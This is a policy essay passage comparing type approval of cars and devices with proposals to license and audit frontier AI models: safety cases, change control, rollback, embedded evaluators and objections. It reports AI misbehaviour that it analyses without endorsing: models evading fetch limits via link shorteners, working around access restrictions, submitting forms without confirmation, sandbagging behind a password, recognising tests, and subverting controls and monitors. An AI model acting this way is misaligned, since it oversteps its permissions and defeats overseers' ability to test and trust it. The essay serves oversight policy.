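The design closest to type approval is Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the FAA's certification of aircraft. A developer planning to train a model with more than a set amount of computation would first need a training authorisation. During training, the regulator would draw up requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. Once the developer had run the experiments, the regulator would repeat a sample of them, preferably without announcing which.

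A model that passed would get a deployment card listing the conditions under which the developer could offer it. Any other deployment would be illegal. The model would also get instructions for continued safety, based on the FAA's rules for keeping aircraft airworthy. The regulator and the developer would retest the model periodically, using the newest methods of drawing out its abilities. The developer would give notice before fine-tuning the model to fix a safety problem, but could usually keep it in service while some of the tests were rerun. The regulator could suspend or revoke the certificate.

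*Certified Safe* grades the obstacles to this plan and calls five of them "deep", meaning the plan cannot succeed without much more work. Two concern testing, because nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements for a safe model, or how to design an experiment that proves a model meets each one. Regulators of automated driving had the same difficulty, which is largely why they turned from fixed tests to safety cases.

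The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew on interviews with 20 experts and took the FDA as its model. It recommended requiring approval for general-purpose models, and a second approval for their use in high-risk fields. Developers would document planned and foreseeable modifications, as medical device makers do in a change control plan. But the AI Now Institute (2024) argued that the FDA's approach translates best to finished applications, where an examiner can check safety and effectiveness, and that approving the underlying model may be intractable. Still, it saw a large advantage in review before sale, because the maker has to prove that its product is safe, whereas otherwise an agency has to prove harm, often after it is too late to remedy.

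In 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each published a blueprint for US federal law, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's appeared alongside a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act. But ARI found that no existing law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It also said that each of the three companies had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments in the previous two years. With an approval authority, somebody other than the developer would decide whether its safety practices were adequate.

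### Regulating the developer instead

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models. It might apply to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and development.

They argue, in part, that training computation has become a poor guide to risk. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, was a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics because it spent longer reasoning about each question. They also doubt that a law can define a "new" model when developers fine-tune, combine and extend existing ones. They compare frontier developers to banks, whose products can suddenly become dangerous if an internal process fails, whereas a drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become riskier because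 of something its maker does later.

Under their scheme, a developer would disclose at regular intervals any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found. Between those dates, it would disclose any major decision likely to increase capability or risk substantially, whatever it called the resulting product.

This would settle whether an altered model is a new one, but not what counts as a "major" decision, which the developer would still judge, much as a device maker judges whether a change is "significant". The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot produced no evidence that well-run companies make safer software, so an audit of the developer is a weak substitute for testing what it sells. UN Regulation No. 185 requires both auditing and testing, which looks like the better precedent. An authority could continuously audit a developer's security, monitoring and incident handling, and separately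 approve the riskier ways of offering its models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that if dangerous capabilities spread to smaller developers, their approach would miss those developers' models, and they say they have no very good answer to this. They worry less about companies splitting up to stay under the spending threshold, because courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one.

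### Six mechanisms and how they could fail

| Mechanism | What it would certify | Who would act | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version identifier | Which weights, instructions, tools, running time and safeguards are in use | The developer issues it, and the authority checks it on the developer's servers | Customers add tools that the developer cannot see |
| Changes authorised in advance | Listed changes that pass listed tests | The authority sets pass marks, and the developer runs the tests | A change has an effect that no test measures |
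| Revised safety case | An argument that the current configuration is acceptably safe | The developer revises it, and the authority accepts or refuses it | Examiners miss a false assumption |
| Limited permission | Use by certain customers or with certain tools | The authority sets limits, and the developer enforces them | Nobody has said what evidence would lift the limits |
| Incident reporting | Nothing by itself, but it tests the other approvals | Developers and customers report, and the authority investigates | The reports give no rate, or the developer decides what counts |
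| Suspension and rollback | The developer's ability to switch off a function or restore an older version | The developer, on the authority's order or at an agreed trigger | The weights are public, or the older version has the same fault |

Identifiers would have to cover much more than a car's RXSWIN does. If customers can switch 20 tools on or off independently, there are just over a million possible combinations, too many for an authority to approve individually. The authority could instead approve limits, such as a list of permitted tools and a maximum running time, and test the combinations it expects to be most dangerous.

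The authority also has to know that customers are using the model it certified. *Certified Safe* warns that a developer could certify one model and deploy another, and counts this among the deep problems. It adds that a developer could make a model imitate a weaker one unless the prompt contains a password. An examiner who can only send questions over the internet would struggle to detect either trick. An examiner with access to the developer's servers could check for a swapped model by comparing the hash of the running weights with that of the tested weights.

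**Authorising changes in advance** suits narrow changes with measurable effects, such as a better filter for questions about nerve agents. It works badly for a new generation of models, because the developer can't list abilities it doesn't yet know the model will have. Even for small changes, the plan needs to include tests of behaviour the developer doesn't intend to change. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, could have met the requirements of a plan written in advance, since no release test measured flattery. The side-by-side comparison suggested for the retrained pedestrian detector would help here too, if the developer also compared the update with the version first approved.

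**Safety cases** for changing software are an established idea. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) has engineers review and reissue the safety case after each design change, weighing the risk of updating against the risk of not updating. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) extends this to retraining, new tools and new agent software. The developer compares each configuration with the previous one, sets alert thresholds, and keeps evidence that the rollback controls work.

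A safety case can also become outdated without any update to the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) notes that users may discover a way around the safeguards, or that a step towards some harm may get easier for reasons unrelated to AI. The authority therefore needs the power to reopen an approval even when the model has not changed.

A good safety case makes claims that somebody could prove false. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, proposes a method built around checking such claims. Apollo's companion piece, *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), sets out four: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developer's controls, that strong tests find no tendency to do so, that the model has never tried it during internal use, and that monitors would detect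 reasoning about it. Separate claims help an examiner decide what to recheck. A new training run casts doubt on the first claim, while a new tool does not affect the first but may cast doubt on the third.

**Limited permission** is probably easier to enforce for a hosted model than for a car, because the developer can control each customer's account. Regulators first allowed lane keeping only up to 60 km/h in separated traffic, then allowed more on stated conditions. OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 in June was similar, but outsiders could not tell what evidence would end the restriction.

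**Incident reporting** also has an advantage over its medical counterpart, because a developer that hosts its model can count every task, whereas a hospital may never learn which tumours its software missed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a voluntary report, describes cases in which the company's model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on what it could fetch. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact. None would come near California's definition of a catastrophe, but an authority would want to know how often they happen, just as it would with robotaxis that enter closed lanes without hitting anyone.

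**Suspension and rollback** can be quick, as with GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored in about a day. An approval could require the developer to keep the previous version ready to run and be able to disable each tool separately.

### One update through the whole scheme

Suppose an authority has approved a model that writes and runs code in a sealed environment for up to half an hour per task. In testing, it took an unauthorised action in about one task in 1,000, and the environment contained the effects. The developer now wants to keep the same weights but let the model work for eight hours and use a web browser that can fill in forms.

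The update changes the model's tools and running time but not its weights, so it changes the identifier only if the identifier also covers tools or running time. The developer checks its plan of authorised changes, which allows tasks of up to an hour and tools that only read web pages. The update exceeds both limits, so the developer has to apply to the authority.

It then goes through the safety case. The claim that the model cannot reach outside computers is now false. The figure of one task in 1,000 is also out of date, because an eight-hour task contains 16 half-hour periods. If the rate per half hour stayed the same, the chance of at least one unauthorised action in a task would be 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. The real chance could be higher if the model loses track of its instructions during long tasks, so the developer has to measure it.

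The developer adds a safeguard that requires the user to confirm before the browser submits a form. It wants to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one task in 1,000 leads to a serious unauthorised external action. By the rule of three, this requires about 3,000 tasks without such an action. At eight hours each, the tasks would take 24,000 hours, but 1,000 copies of the model working in parallel could finish in a day, faster than any carmaker can test. However, the test websites have to be imitations, and the model might detect this.

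Suppose the model passes. The authority first allows the browser for 200 vetted companies, with a two-hour limit per task. If they run 300,000 tasks without a serious incident, the rate of serious incidents in such tasks is probably below one in 100,000. The rate for eight-hour tasks would still be unknown, so the authority might raise the limit to four hours next. The trial would also be weak evidence about misuse, since vetted companies include few attackers. Before a public release, the authority would want separate tests by people trying to make the model do harm.

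In the third week of the four-hour stage, two customers report that the model submitted forms without asking. It had found websites where opening a particular link submits the form, just as pressing the button does. The safety case was based on the assumption that the button was the only way to submit a form. Two such reports in a week are a trigger under the approval, so the developer switches off the browser within the hour and leaves the rest of the model running. The developer cannot withdraw the forms already sent. It corrects the assumption, blocks such links, and repeats the test on new tasks.

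The hypothetical scheme goes further than the EU's code of practice by adding a decision by the authority, published conditions for widening access, and a trigger agreed in advance.

It still has a gap, because a customer could write its own browser software, run the originally approved model for half an hour, save its notes and restart it 15 times. This would work much like the eight-hour version without changing any identifier. The developer might spot the pattern in its logs, but a business working through a long list of unrelated tasks could produce the same pattern. Limits on tools and running time would therefore mostly just slow down a determined customer.

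### Assessors inside the companies

Someone other than the developer has to check the logs and the safety case. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting outside evaluators work inside their companies.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. Severe harm may occur while a developer uses a model internally, much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, and models may realise that they are being tested. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had tried a broader approach earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR assessed a one-month period instead of a release, so nobody had to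 decide which updates needed a review.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. But Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

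METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is more than the public can learn from RDW's file on Tesla, but they still can't check the reasoning.

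OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, each with a narrower task.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and later a test of its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
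| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

The terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and OpenAI's announcement as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement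 fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

Short pilots also work poorly for models that keep changing, because a six-week assessment could easily fall between two major updates. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September proposal from the research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising urgent concerns.

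Independence is the other weak point. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, though it said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what assessors should see or how they should report. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would bar assessors from other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. A consultancy could breach that condition by deploying a developer's models for clients while evaluating that developer.

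Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and, by its own account, some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic can also revoke any authority it has granted METR. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

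Gyges is right about authority but too dismissive of what access can reveal. These assessors do the work of what type approval calls a technical service, the laboratory that tests a car for an approval authority. But they have no such authority to report to. An authority would receive the unredacted results and could refuse permission. It could also designate the laboratories, so that developers did not choose their own.

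### Weaknesses that cars and devices already had

A general-purpose model has no operational design domain, as a car does, or intended use, as a medical device does, and the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that the FDA's methods largely assess products in narrow contexts. The difference is one of degree, since a car on city streets already encounters more situations than anyone can list. An authority can't limit what people ask a model, but it can partly make up for the missing boundary by limiting what the model can access, such as bank accounts or laboratory equipment.

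Frontier models also have no agreed benchmark equivalent to the competent and careful driver. That benchmark gave examiners something to calculate, even though it was never very precise and the two simulated drivers in the lane-keeping rule differ widely. A model's developer can compare a new configuration with the previous one, but this helps only if the previous one was acceptable. A human assistant doesn't work as a benchmark either, because no human assistant works for millions of strangers at once.

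Regulators have faced products that recognise a test before, as with Volkswagen's diesels. The UK AI Security Institute reported a harder version of this problem in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). It replayed a test in which an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The result therefore does not show whether the models have become safer or better at noticing tests.

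Examiners can check records of a model's real use, including use inside the company that developed it, just as regulators test car emissions on public roads. They can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it identified a task as a possible test, provided that the reasoning stays readable and reflects what the model does.

Medical regulation already addresses harm that can occur before release. The FDA controls when a developer may test a drug or device on people, as well as when it may sell it. *Certified Safe* likewise places its first approval before training. The incidents in the summer of 2026 suggest a narrower requirement as well, that a developer get its containment approved before running hazardous tests on a highly capable model.

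### Weaknesses with no close precedent

A low average failure rate in testing is much weaker evidence of safety for a model than for brakes, because users can deliberately search for ways to make a model fail. Some people misuse cars, including Tesla drivers who defeat the attention checks, but road traffic does not search for the one situation in which a car fails. Suppose a model's safeguards fail in one of every 1,000 attempts to get dangerous help. If the attempts are independent, someone who tries 693 times has an even chance of succeeding at least once. That person can then publish the method, and the failure rate for everyone who copies it may be close to 100%.

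Approval is harder still for models whose weights are publicly released. A carmaker can recall cars it has sold, with registration records to help find them, but the developer of an open model cannot update, count or withdraw the copies. The Ada Lovelace Institute would require hosting platforms to restrict harmful models, which would stop new downloads from those platforms but not the use of existing copies. Approval before release is therefore the only effective control, and testers have to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. *Certified Safe* recommends considering such fine-tuning in tests of open models. Many open models would pass because they could do little harm even without safeguards. Limits on access and plans for rollback would not help with a model that failed.

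The last difference is how fast frontier models improve. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that models complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about 180-fold in the 27 months the UN forum took to raise the lane-keeping limit, and 32-fold in the 18 months RDW took to review Tesla's system. The trend may slow, and longer tasks do not translate directly into greater danger. Even so, capability limits written into a statute would probably be obsolete before they took effect. A legislature would do better to set the procedure in law and let the authority change the tests within weeks.

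### The case against licensing

Many critics think it is too early for licensing because the science of testing is immature. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the methods and independence of outside evaluators. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a law that applied only to models with certain dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for those properties.

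These arguments are strong against a certificate that declares a model safe, but weaker against permission for a stated configuration, with limits and an expiry date. The critics' alternative is also less attractive than it was in 2025. ARI wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. Published tests, even imperfect ones, would be better than unspecified criteria.

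Competition is a more lasting concern. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which favours approval, accepts that high compliance costs could reduce the number of developers and benefit large companies. *Certified Safe* rates the burden on small firms as a shallow problem, since its threshold would exempt them, but treats possible damage to America's lead in AI as a deep one. The threshold protects small firms only while dangerous models remain expensive to train. Delays would also harm users, though an authority could let developers reverse an update or tighten a safeguard at once and explain afterwards, as with urgent repairs to cars.

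Capture may be the hardest problem to prevent. Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, and the Ada Lovelace Institute warns that an agency dependent on their expertise could come to share the companies' interests. Boeing's certification of the 737 MAX shows how relying on a company's expertise can go wrong even at an experienced agency. The institute reported that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had more than 1,000 staff and £140 million in revenue, and argued that an EU agency for AI would need far more money. Even after its planned expansion, the Commission's enforcement unit will have less than a tenth as many staff as the British regulator.

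The institute suggests that large developers could pay part of the cost. The Dutch experience with Tesla is a reason to make this a compulsory levy paid into a common fund, so that no developer can withhold payment while the authority is reviewing its model.
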